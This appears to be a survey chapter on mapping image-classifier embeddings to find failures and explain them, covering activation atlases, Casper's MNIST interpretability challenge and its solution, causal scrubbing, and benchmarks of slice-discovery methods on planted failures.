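This design applies UMAP before the tour, so the tour inherits UMAP's distortions. *dtour* (2026) describes a way to check for them by showing a UMAP map beside a tour of the principal components used to make it. In a dataset of 276,000 mouse brain cells, UMAP split one type of cell into two distant clusters, but the cells stayed together throughout the linear tour. The split therefore came from UMAP, unless it lay along a direction the tour did not show. The same comparison would work for image embeddings.

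### Mapping the classifier's answers

A map can also start from the classifier's answers instead of its embeddings. Xu, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*, object that t-SNE maps show well-separated groups even when many images lie near the boundary between two classes, so a viewer may conclude that the classifier is confident about all of them. They propose four design principles for a map of a classifier:

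- Images cluster by predicted class, and the classifier's confidence falls steadily from the centre of each cluster outwards.
- Clusters that lie closer together belong to classes that the classifier is more likely to confuse.
- Images with unusual class probabilities are easy to spot.
- Images that lie close together have similar class probabilities.

Their method, DarkSight, gives each image a position on the plane and trains a simple "student" classifier that receives only that position. It adjusts the positions and the student together to minimise

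(1/N) Σ_i D(P_T(·|x_i), P_S(·|y_i))

where P_T(·|x_i) is the original network's list of probabilities for image i, P_S(·|y_i) is the student's list for the image's position, N is the number of images and D measures the mismatch between the lists. On CIFAR-10, the student gave the same answer as the network for 99.7 per cent of images, so two numbers per image were enough to reproduce nearly all of its answers.

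On the resulting map, a curve of points joined the clusters for planes and birds, and the network's top prediction changed smoothly from one class to the other along the curve. Xu and colleagues examined a stretch with 38 uncertain images, which t-SNE had placed on top of one another in a small area. t-SNE maps of penultimate-layer embeddings also scattered confident and uncertain images throughout each cluster, so an image's position within its cluster was a poor guide to the network's confidence.

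DarkSight does not fully meet its own second principle. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring clusters sometimes belong to classes that the network seldom confuses, although clusters that directly touch tend to belong to classes it does confuse. DarkSight also maps only the network's output probabilities, so two images with the same probabilities have the same best position, even if their embeddings are very different. Such a map is therefore better for finding doubtful cases than for working out why they are doubtful.

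### Watching a classifier train

In *DeepVisualInsight* (2022), Yang, Lin and colleagues add the region of each class to the map and show how it changes during training. They train one network to turn embeddings into positions on the plane and another to turn positions back into embeddings. For any spot on the map, including an empty one, the program reconstructs an embedding, runs the classifier on it and colours the spot by the predicted class. Spots where the top two scores are nearly equal are white and mark the boundaries between classes.

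The method is designed to preserve each image's neighbours and its nearest boundary points, to reconstruct embeddings that resemble the originals, and to make maps of consecutive epochs change gradually. To obtain boundary points, Yang and colleagues blend pairs of images from different classes until the classifier scores the two classes almost equally. In their tests, t-SNE preserved the neighbours of training images far better than any other method, but it preserved nearby boundary points less well and could not place new images.

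Yang and colleagues used the tool to watch a CIFAR-10 classifier adapt to adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to fool it. Its accuracy on these rose from 51.3 to 68.8 per cent, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3 to 89.9 per cent. One cat photograph on the map illustrates the trade-off. As training drew ten nearby adversarial images labelled "dog" into dog territory, the cat photograph moved there too. In another run, they gave 10 per cent of the training images wrong labels. These images stayed in their original territory through the early and middle epochs and moved to that of their false labels only late in training. An image that changes territory late may therefore be worth checking for a labelling mistake.

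The coloured background shows the classifier's predictions for reconstructed embeddings, which may not correspond to any photograph. The map also covers only a two-dimensional surface in the 512-dimensional embedding space, so most of the decision boundary lies outside it. Movement between epochs looks smooth partly because the method penalises abrupt changes.

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) maps classes rather than individual images. Its method, GRAPHIC, draws each class as a point and adds an arrow from one class to another whose thickness shows how often the first is mistaken for the second. To do this for a hidden layer, GRAPHIC trains a linear classifier to predict the network's answers from that layer's embeddings, then counts that classifier's errors on images not used to train it.

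One study tracked ResNet-50 as it trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. After one epoch, when accuracy was 3.14 per cent, most of the confusion was towards a few classes, especially computer keyboard, sea and possum. When the training images were shown in a different order, with the same starting weights, the confusion was towards different classes. Patterns on an early map may therefore depend on incidental details such as the order of the data. By epoch 26, people, trees and animals had formed recognisable groups, and by epoch 71 there was less confusion between groups.

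One arrow in an intermediate layer ran from flatfish to man, with none running back, because many of the flatfish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. People and fish were also entangled in GoogLeNet, a different network trained on different images, so the pattern probably comes more from how people photograph fish than from either network's design.

### The activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the photographs on the map with synthetic images. They studied InceptionV1, which is another name for GoogLeNet. A convolutional layer computes a separate list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each of many overlapping patches of a picture. An atlas maps these patches and not whole images, and the team built it in six steps:

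1. They ran a million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through the network and kept one activation vector from a random position in each image, avoiding the edges.
2. They used UMAP to place the million vectors on a plane.
3. They laid a grid over the plane.
4. They averaged all the vectors in each cell.
5. For each average, an optimisation program adjusted an image step by step until it produced a similar activation vector. The result is a synthetic icon of what the cell's patches have in common.
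6. They labelled each cell with the class that its vectors support most strongly.

In the fifth step, the program maximises (h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n, where v is the cell's average vector and h is the vector the image currently produces. This equals h · v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them, so the program favours images whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as v over images whose vectors are merely long.

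The sixth step uses an attribution method that calculates the contribution of a vector h to class c as h · ∇_h logit_c. The gradient is the rate at which the logit for c would rise as each number in h rose. The formula multiplies each number by its rate and adds up the products. The result is an approximation except in the last layer before the class scores.

Atlases of early layers showed textures and simple patterns, those of middle layers showed parts such as eyes, leaves and water, and those of the last layers showed things close to whole classes. In the last layer, for example, the evidence for "fireboat" lay in areas that closely matched the class, while in an earlier layer it was spread over separate areas for windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", but the network could distinguish the two classes by the buildings around a streetcar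 and the water around a fireboat.

To compare two classes directly, Carter and colleagues made the horizontal axis the difference between a vector's contributions to the two logits, so that horizontal position had a definite meaning. Three comparisons produced predictions they could test:

| Classes compared | What the icons showed | The prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frying pan and wok | Noodles on the wok side | Adding noodles turns "frying pan" into "wok" |
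| Snorkel and scuba diver | A shiny, round metal object on the diver side, which also supports "steam locomotive" | Adding a locomotive-like object turns "snorkel" into "scuba diver" |
| Grey whale and great white shark | A pattern on the shark side that fits both a shark's mouth and the red stitching of a baseball | Adding a baseball turns "grey whale" into "great white shark" |

Researchers at OpenAI and Google, who developed the atlases, tested the predictions by pasting small pictures into photographs. A small baseball changed the classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", as predicted, and a larger one changed it to "baseball". They also tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches produced the predicted class in about two in five images, and in about one in two when the team chose the best corner and size for each image.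 They compared each patch with one of random noise to check that it did not work merely by covering up the original object. OpenAI reported a success rate of 45 per cent for the noodles and up to 93 per cent for some other patches.

People used the atlas to predict errors they had not yet seen, so these tests are stronger evidence than the picture alone. But Carter and colleagues chose the comparisons because they looked interesting. They caution that not every pair of classes yields such a patch, that some icons have no effect when pasted in, and that they tested only one network. They think a systematic search would probably find patches more efficiently.

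They list other limits. An atlas depends on the UMAP or t-SNE settings and the grid size, since a badly chosen cell size can average away important features. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the atlases of different layers. Atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, so they are inadequate for guiding improvements to a model. A cell's average may not lie close to any vector the network produced. The team tried standard clustering methods, which avoid this problem, but judged the resulting icons less interpretable.

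The atlas shows combinations of neurons because Carter and colleagues considered neurons hard to understand in isolation. For example, one neuron in the same network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). An atlas also shows which combinations of neurons occur in real images, which a catalogue of individual neurons would not show even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

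A map can also plot a classifier's units. *DORA* (2022) presents a "representation atlas" in which each point is one of the 1,000 outputs of an ImageNet classifier. The atlas can show which outputs behave alike, but it does not plot input images.

### Synthetic icons and photographs

An icon can separate features that always occur together in photographs. The atlas had separate icons for water, windows and cranes, with a measurement of how strongly each supported "fireboat". The baseball would have been harder to find from photographs, since few pictures of sharks contain one.

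Icons have to be interpreted, though, and the same icon can look like two different things. The metal object that supported "scuba diver" was presumably an air tank, but its strongest link was to locomotives. An icon also represents an average, so a viewer can't see how much the patches in a cell vary or find one that doesn't belong. Icons also have no correct labels, so a viewer can't use them to check whether the classifier was right. Only real photographs revealed the anglers behind the confusion between flatfish and men.

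In *Concept splatters*, Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) point out that grids of photographs and grids of icons both sample the images, so rare categories and subtle variations may get lost. They also note that researchers often choose by hand the examples that illustrate their maps. In one of their own maps, a few bags and trousers lie among the dresses, and the examples suggest that the network responded to their long shape. They rightly call this speculation, since it rests on only four photographs. Viewers can guard against unrepresentative examples by looking at images drawn at random from the cluster and at the original photographs behind an icon.

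### From a pattern to a claim

Observation is a good source of hypotheses about which images a network treats as similar and which classes it confuses, but finding the cause of a pattern requires changing the images. Fröhlich and colleagues saw that their network often mistook maples for oaks, and noticed that the maples in the collection tended to have red or yellow leaves while the oaks were mostly green. They recoloured five photographs of each. The probability of "oak" fell consistently for the oaks, and the network correctly classified one maple that it had previously called an oak. Ten images is a small sample, but the edits provide evidence that leaf colour is a cause of the confusion, which the confusion graph alone could not.

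Frequent confusion between classes may also come from ambiguous labels. The same network often mixed up boys, girls and babies, so Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label the pictures. They made fewer errors than the network overall but confused the same classes. Some of these images have no clearly correct label, so errors on them are weak evidence that the model failed.

Neither the size of a cluster nor the success rate of a patch shows how often the classifier errs. The 45 per cent for noodles applies to photographs with noodles pasted into a corner. How often noodles cause errors in ordinary use depends on how many frying pans contain noodles and how the classifier labels those pictures. Testing the second requires new photographs of frying pans with noodles.

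A viewer also can't conclude from an ordinary-looking map that there is nothing to find. The two kinds of sandal were distinct in the embeddings, but the t-SNE maps did not clearly separate them, and an atlas that keeps one patch per image can easily miss a small detail. Researchers need cases with known answers to learn how often people overlook something important or see something that isn't there.

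## A case report: recovering a hidden labelling rule

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made up a rule that divides pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, trained a small network on the resulting labels, and published the network but not the rule. Casper challenged others to work out the rule and explain how the network carries it out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how the internal parts of a network produce its outputs. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that Casper thought people in the field too often picked networks and tasks that suited their methods, so the challenge chose the network for them.

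The pictures came from MNIST, and the rule put about half of them in each class. Casper gave four hints: there were two labels, the network got 95.58 per cent of the test images right, one sentence was enough to describe the rule, and one particular picture of a handwritten 1 might help. Contestants could download the digits but not the secret labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published a solution in May 2023, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, and Casper confirmed it.

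### A map shaped like a V

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's post describes a network with two convolutional layers, then a layer that maps 400 numbers to 200, and a final layer that maps those 200 to two logits. The embedding consists of the 200 numbers, each the activation of one unit. Because there are only two classes, a single direction in this 200-dimensional space, w_1 − w_0, gives the difference between the logits and so determines the network's answer.

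Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran PCA on the embeddings and plotted the first two dimensions, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance. The points formed a V. When they coloured each point by the network's answer, class 0 lay at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They also drew the logit-difference direction on the map. It ran vertically, in line with the corner, so height on this map tracked the network's answer. Most embedding maps can't be relied on to have this property.

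The two arms suggested that class 1 contained two kinds of picture, with class 0 somewhere in between. The shape alone was not enough to identify the two kinds.

### Finding the two patterns

To find out, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made synthetic images, much like the activation atlas's icons, that strongly excited a chosen unit or direction. The images for the two arms, the two principal components and the logit difference were hard to interpret, but those for individual units were clearer. Some contained a bright stroke shaped like a 1, and others contained the same stroke in negative. The units with bright strokes contributed most to the right arm, and those with negative strokes contributed most to the left.

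This made them think of the clue. They plotted its embedding on the map and found that it was the outermost point of the right arm. Next they looked at the outermost point of the left arm, a handwritten 0, but this didn't help. They then went back to the synthetic images and inverted the clue, changing each pixel value c to 1 − c. The inverted clue matched the direction of the left arm perfectly.

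The 0 was probably misleading because MNIST has no inverted digits. Its images show bright strokes on black, whereas an inverted 1 is a dark stroke on a white square. The thumbnails therefore could not show the pattern behind the left arm, only a rough substitute.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn still needed an exact rule, and they found it by trial and error. They gave each image a score, x · (c − 0.5), where x is the image's list of pixel values and c is the clue's. They judged candidate scores partly by how cleanly a histogram separated the two labels, and partly by how closely the score followed the first principal component. The map thus gave them a continuous measure of whether a new idea was better than the last one. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, their final rule is

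class 0 if −67.9 < x · (c − 0.5) < −30.4, and class 1 otherwise

The post gives the thresholds as −17,305 and −7,762 because it uses pixel values up to 255. About 17,000 digits score above the higher threshold, 14,000 below the lower one and 29,000 between them. A misprinted label in the summary at the top of the post puts every image in class 0. Images clearly like the clue and images clearly unlike it should both be in class 1.

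Multiplying out the score gives x · c − ½Σx, which is the image's overlap with the clue minus half its total brightness. This probably explains the 0 at the end of the left arm. A thick 0 has many bright pixels, but few of them fall on a stroke down the middle.

The rule agrees with the network on 96.2 per cent of images. A perfect statement of Casper's rule would agree with it on 95.58 per cent of the test images, because that is the network's accuracy, so the recovered rule could hardly do much better. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn think the disagreements are plausibly the network's own errors. If so, the rule explains the network's correct answers, and someone looking for failures would have to start with the remaining 4 per cent.

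### Why the two rules match

Casper had defined the rule in terms of L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. Images at a small or a large distance from the clue got label 1, and images at a medium distance got label 0. This sounds different from the rule that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but the two are equivalent if the clue is purely black and white. For a single pixel with value x in the image and c in the clue,

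|x − c| = c − 2x(c − 0.5)

If the clue's pixel is black, c is 0 and both sides equal x. If it is white, c is 1 and both sides equal 1 − x. Adding up all the pixels gives

L1 distance = N − 2x · (c − 0.5)

where N is the number of white pixels in the clue and is the same for every image. Whenever the score rises by 1, the distance falls by 2, so a band of middle scores is also a band of middle distances. In these terms, class 0 contains the images whose distance from the clue lies between N + 60.9 and N + 135.7.

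Scanned digits usually have some grey pixels at the edges of their strokes, and the equation is only approximate for these pixels. If c is 0.5, for example, the right-hand side is always 0.5, while the true difference can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The error never exceeds 0.5 per grey pixel.

### Switching units off

A rule can predict a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn claimed that 48 units detect similarity to the clue, 31 detect similarity to the inverted clue, and the other 121 do nothing useful. They tested this with ablation, replacing a unit's activation with another value and checking whether the output changes.

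They first set detectors to zero, expecting this to switch them off. When they did this to the 31 inverted-clue detectors, almost every image moved to class 1. They then calculated how much each group contributed to the logit difference for individual images, and found that the 31 detectors rest below zero. Setting them to zero therefore raises them, much as if they had partly detected their pattern. From the first result alone, one could have concluded that these detectors push images towards class 0, when they actually push them towards class 1.

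*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies language models, points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Common alternatives are a unit's average activation and its activation on a different input. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, setting activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. The neutral value depends on the network, so checking the resting levels helps in choosing one.

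Every unit that mattered pushed images towards class 1 when it fired, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn switched units off by setting each one to its lowest activation on any image in the dataset. Among images more like the inverted clue, switching off the 31 inverted-clue detectors cut agreement with the network's original answers to 50 per cent, while switching off the other 48 detectors had barely any effect. Among images more like the clue, only the other 48 mattered. About half of all images belong to class 0, so agreement would be roughly 50 per cent if the network assigned every image to class 0.

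### Swapping activations between images

The most demanding test used causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if a unit is useless, replacing its activation with one from any other image should not change the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains. Redwood Research prefers swapping activations to replacing them with zeros or averages because swapping keeps the unit's usual range of values and removes only its connection to the current image.

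Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made three kinds of swap at the same time:

- Each of the 121 useless units received its activation on a random image.
- A detector that should be inactive on the current image received its activation on another image where it should also be inactive.
- A detector that should be active received its activation on an image with a similar score.

Between 93 and 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same when the scores in the third kind of swap matched to within about 1 per cent. This strongly supports an explanation that sorts 200 units into three groups. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn take the result to mean that about 6 per cent of the network's behaviour doesn't fit their explanation.

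The test is less informative about exactly what the detectors compute. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing won't detect the mistake if someone confuses one feature with another that is highly correlated with it. The score and the L1 distance are almost perfectly correlated, so the swaps can't show which better describes what the units do. Swapping inputs with similar scores is also looser than the original method, which allows swaps only between inputs that are exactly equal according to the explanation.

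Wrong explanations can also pass causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that is supposed to report whether two bits differ but always outputs the first bit. The false explanation that it outputs the second bit gets a perfect score, because the swaps correct as many answers as they spoil, and the model is right half the time both before and after. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's measure avoids this particular problem. They counted how many of the network's own labels changed, so a swap that corrected a mistake counted against their explanation as much as one that caused a mistake. By that measure, the false explanation would score only 50 per cent.

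### What the map contributed

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn name PCA and the synthetic images as their most useful tools. They learned from the map that class 1 had two parts, and later used it to compare candidate rules. But they needed the synthetic images to see that one part was the negative of the other, and the interventions to show that the units caused the answers. Pasting in the baseball was a similar test for the activation atlas.

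The clue's contribution is harder to separate from the map's. Its position at the tip of an arm was informative only because Casper had already singled it out. On an ordinary map it would have been one thumbnail among thousands, and the solvers would have had to reconstruct the pattern from rather stripy synthetic images. Casper regrets giving the hint, which let one person find the labelling rule just by playing with the model, without examining its internals. But Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

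*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that this rule can be recovered without a clue, though from a different network. Pearce and colleagues trained a new network on the same kind of task, with a layer that multiplies pairs of inputs. Apart from a constant, the logit difference in such a network is a sum of terms λ(v · x)², and anyone with the weights can calculate each pattern v and its strength λ. One term dominated, and its pattern matched the target digit. Because v · x is squared, the term is large both for images that strongly match the pattern and for images that strongly match its negative, as the rule requires. Pearce and colleagues needed neither the dataset nor a hint, but their method doesn't work on Casper's original network.

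Reading weights is less reliable when the reader has to guess what the training data were. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave a language model the weights of small networks. The model could name some of the networks' tasks but tended to guess familiar datasets.

### How far the case generalises

Casper calls the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and had expected the challenge to go unsolved for longer. Several other people who tried one or both of the challenges got stuck. But Casper also describes the challenges as "completely toy".

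The network was so easy to interpret partly because it is small, but the labelling rule probably mattered more. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has yet interpreted, while the 200-unit layer here alone has about 80,000 weights. The rule depends on one number per image, and the network only had to separate the middle of that number's range from both ends, so an almost flat embedding was enough. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 classes, and Li and Scheidegger's results for GoogLeNet suggest that a two-dimensional map of such a classifier can't be expected to contain nearly everything that matters.

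Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also worked on Casper's second challenge, in which a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes. In their post on it, they estimate that each challenge took them about 24 working hours, not counting further tests and writing. PCA again separated the labels clearly, and two directions on the map were enough to reproduce 97.4 per cent of the network's answers. But they could not recover the labelling rule, which combined three inequalities with a repeating pattern. They argued that the network had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps, although *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* disputes this and proposes a more orderly algorithm. A map that separates the labels clearly can therefore help reproduce a network's answers without revealing the rule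 behind the labels.

Casper and colleagues later held a competition on finding model failures, which neither challenge had covered. It used an ImageNet classifier with planted faults. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries by the time the competition closed in March 2024.

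## Experiments with planted failures

Casper's competition followed a common design, in which experimenters build a failure into a classifier and check whether a method finds it. Because they know the failures in advance, they can count misses and false alarms. For embedding maps, these experiments test whether images that a classifier gets wrong for the same reason lie close together on the map.

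### Subclasses hidden under one label

Many failures affect one kind of image within a class, such as one breed of dog. A map can reveal such a failure only if the embeddings separate that kind from the rest of the class, even though the labels don't. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) tested whether embeddings do this in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. They merged ImageNet classes into broader ones and trained networks on the broad labels alone. They then clustered the embeddings of held-out images from each broad class and measured how well the clusters matched the original classes.

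In a dataset with 13 broad classes of four subclasses each, the match was better than chance but poor. When they shuffled the subclasses so that each broad class contained four unrelated ones, the match improved substantially. They suggest that a network can recognise related subclasses by their shared features and ignore the differences, but may have to learn separate features for unrelated subclasses. A dog breed that the classifier handles badly may therefore be hard to find on the map, since it looks so much like other breeds.

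The groups also varied between networks. In three training runs of the same design, the clusters matched the true subclasses about equally well, but the runs mostly grouped different images together. The runs agreed much more in the last layers of networks trained on the shuffled classes. So a faint group on one network's map may disappear after retraining, even if the new network is just as accurate.

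### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods automate the search for failures. They take a classifier and a set of labelled images, and return groups of images that the classifier handles badly and that ideally share a feature a person can name. Most compute an embedding for each image, sometimes reduce it to fewer dimensions, group the embeddings and rank the groups by error. Someone who looks for clusters of errors on an embedding map does much the same by eye.

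Spotlight skips the reduction. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the penultimate layer for a region with a high average loss, the penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Each image i gets a weight

k_i = max(1 − τ‖h_i − μ‖², 0)

where h_i is its embedding, μ is the centre of the region and τ controls how narrow the region is. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σk_iℓ_i / Σk_i, while keeping the total weight Σk_i above a minimum S. Without this minimum, it could simply pick out the single worst image. For image classifiers, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2 per cent of the dataset. After finding one region, the program lowers the losses of the images in it and searches again.

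On a network that predicts the perceived gender of faces, different spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses had less in common. On ImageNet, many of the highest-loss images had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a slice.

Domino uses embeddings from an outside model. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, chose CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions so that a picture and a fitting text get similar embeddings. They group the images with a Gaussian mixture, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each slice S_j has its own cloud, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions, and the program maximises

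Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i|S_j) · P(y_i|S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i|S_j)^γ

where z_i is the CLIP embedding of image i, y_i its correct label and ŷ_i the classifier's answer. A larger γ favours groups that share the same mistake, and a smaller one favours groups that look alike. To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of its most common class from the slice's own average and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

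### PlaneSpot

PlaneSpot, the method that Plumb and colleagues propose, is the most relevant here because it searches a flat map. It handles one class at a time:

1. It records each image's penultimate-layer embedding and the classifier's confidence in the correct class.
2. It projects the embeddings to two dimensions with scvis, which combines t-SNE's objective with that of an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it), and rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
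3. It adds a third coordinate, the confidence multiplied by a weight w.
4. It fits a Gaussian mixture to these three numbers. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters, sets the number of clusters.
5. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

Each cluster's score is its error rate times its number of errors, which balances severity against size. A cluster of 20 images, all misclassified, scores 1 × 20 = 20. A cluster of 100 images with 50 errors scores 0.5 × 50 = 25 and ranks higher.

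On 20 test cases set aside for tuning, PlaneSpot found 57 per cent of the planted failures using position alone (the weight w at 0) and 95 per cent with w at 0.025. A map that doesn't show the classifier's confidence or errors may therefore leave out much of what a viewer needs to find failures.

### SpotCheck

To compare methods, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of shapes and text. The classifier has to detect whether a picture contains a square. Each dataset varies six to eight features, such as the colour of the circles or the texture of the background. To plant a failure, they chose a combination of five to seven feature values, such as orange striped squares together with text on a speckled background, and gave every training image with that combination the wrong label.

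The experiments used 100 configurations, each with its own dataset, its own ResNet-18 network and one to three planted failures. The networks were right on about 99 per cent of images outside the planted failures and on almost none inside them, so they were unlikely to have other failures for a method to find. Each method received correctly labelled test images of squares and could return up to ten groups.

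For scoring, a group belongs to a planted failure if at least 80 per cent of its images come from that failure. A method covers a failure if the groups belonging to that failure together contain at least 80 per cent of the failure's images. The discovery rate is the fraction of planted failures that the method covers, and the false discovery rate is the fraction of returned groups that belong to no planted failure.

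Suppose a network has one planted failure with 100 images, and a method returns three non-overlapping groups of 50 images. The first group contains 45 images from the failure, the second 13 and the third 42. The first and third belong to the failure and together contain 87 of its images, so the discovery rate is 1. The second group does not belong to it, so the false discovery rate is one third.

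Plumb and colleagues calculated false discovery rates only over the top-ranked groups needed for the discovery rate, and they left out configurations in which a method found nothing. Their false discovery rates are therefore on the low side.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, MS-COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
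| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Barlow, an older method, fits a decision tree to embeddings from a network trained to resist adversarial images.

MS-COCO and OpenImages are collections of photographs with labelled objects. In the MS-COCO tests, networks had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted failures were slices such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The networks did not always learn the intended failure, so Plumb and colleagues kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network's recall, the share of relevant images it detects, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted failure than outside. Although they lowered both thresholds to 50 per cent, every method did much worse than on the synthetic pictures. The researchers could not calculate false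 discovery rates, because networks trained on photographs probably have other failures that nobody planted.

PlaneSpot came first in all three tests, but its lead over Domino on photographs is small. The standard errors there are about 0.05, so the gap on OpenImages could easily be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that searching a flat map did not put PlaneSpot at a disadvantage.

Plumb and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the projection. On 50 synthetic configurations, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.85 with scvis in two dimensions, 0.86 with t-SNE and 0.70 with PCA. With scvis in 16 dimensions, it fell to 0.53. On MS-COCO, scvis and t-SNE both reached 0.48, and PCA reached 0.33. Clustering programs tend to work better in few dimensions, even though the higher-dimensional embeddings don't contain less information. t-SNE tends to exaggerate gaps, which may help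 here because the program only has to tell groups apart, not measure the distance between them.

### What makes failures hard to find

All the methods found a smaller share of the failures when a network had more of them, and most did worse on narrowly defined failures. Both patterns also appeared on MS-COCO. On the synthetic pictures, every method did worse on failures that depended on the square's position.

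The results also depended on the methods' settings. During tuning, Spotlight had a discovery rate of 0.88 when its minimum size was 1 or 2 per cent of the data, but only about half that when the minimum was 0.5 or 4 per cent. Which failures it found differed even between the two good settings. In ordinary use there are no known failures to tune on, so these results probably overstate how well the methods would work.

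PlaneSpot often merged several planted failures into one group. On average, 57 per cent of the images in failures that it missed were in such mixed groups. Plumb and colleagues looked at the maps for the ten configurations where this was worst, and in eight they could easily tell the failures apart by eye. In those cases the map had kept the failures separate and the clustering program had joined them. A person might have separated them better than the program did, although Plumb and colleagues knew which failures to expect.

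### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues had earlier tested slice discovery on a larger and more varied set of cases, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They produced three types of failure:

- In a rare slice, one subclass makes up only 1 to 10 per cent of its class in the training data.
- In a correlation slice, the class tends to occur together with something else, such as a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the network may come to rely on it.
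- In a noisy-label slice, 1 to 30 per cent of the labels in one subclass are wrong.

Rare subjects and misleading correlations are common causes of failure in practice, so these settings are more realistic than wholly mislabelled squares. Some settings used networks trained on the altered data. Others used simulated answers and scattered the errors outside the slice at random, so that there was probably no other failure to find.

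Domino identified 36 per cent of the 1,235 slices, and no earlier method identified more than 23 per cent. For photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the type of failure.

On correlation slices in photographs, however, a simple baseline that only sorted images by their correct label and the classifier's prediction, as in a confusion matrix, beat Domino's mixture model. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, the collapsed lungs it misses are mostly those without drains, so a list of the missed cases already isolates much of the slice.

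Their main measure was precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten top-ranked images that come from the planted slice. It measures a group's purity but not how much of the slice the group covers. Plumb and colleagues give an example where the slice was "people wearing glasses" and Domino returned men wearing glasses. A user could wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased by gender. SpotCheck's coverage threshold guards against this mistake.

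### Grouping images by why they fail

A classifier can misclassify similar-looking images for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that a slice should contain images misclassified for the same reason. They define the reason using influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image were removed and the network retrained. Two test images belong in the same slice if the same training images affect their losses in similar ways.

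A list of influences has one entry for every training image, so their method, InfEmbed, compresses it to about 100 numbers and clusters those. For the final layer, and leaving aside a correction for the curvature of the loss, the similarity of two images is

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (h · h′)

where y is the correct label written as a list of ones and zeros, p is the list of predicted probabilities and h is the penultimate-layer embedding. The second factor compares the embeddings, and the first compares the errors.

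Suppose the classes are "zebra" and "other", and a network gives two zebra photographs a zebra probability of 0.1. Both have the error (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor for the pair is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. A third zebra with a probability of 0.9 has the error (0.1, −0.1), and its first factor with either of the others is 0.18. For a horse that the network calls a zebra with a probability of 0.9, the first factor with either missed zebra is −1.62. InfEmbed would still separate the horse from the missed zebras even if the four embeddings were similar enough for the images to sit close together on a map.

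On networks trained for Domino's settings, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data and failure type. For rare slices in photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 and Domino 0.40. Wang and colleagues also ran SpotCheck using a subset of its features. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85) but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 against 0.07). PlaneSpot had done slightly better in the original tests, with a discovery rate of 0.88 and a false discovery rate of 0.02.

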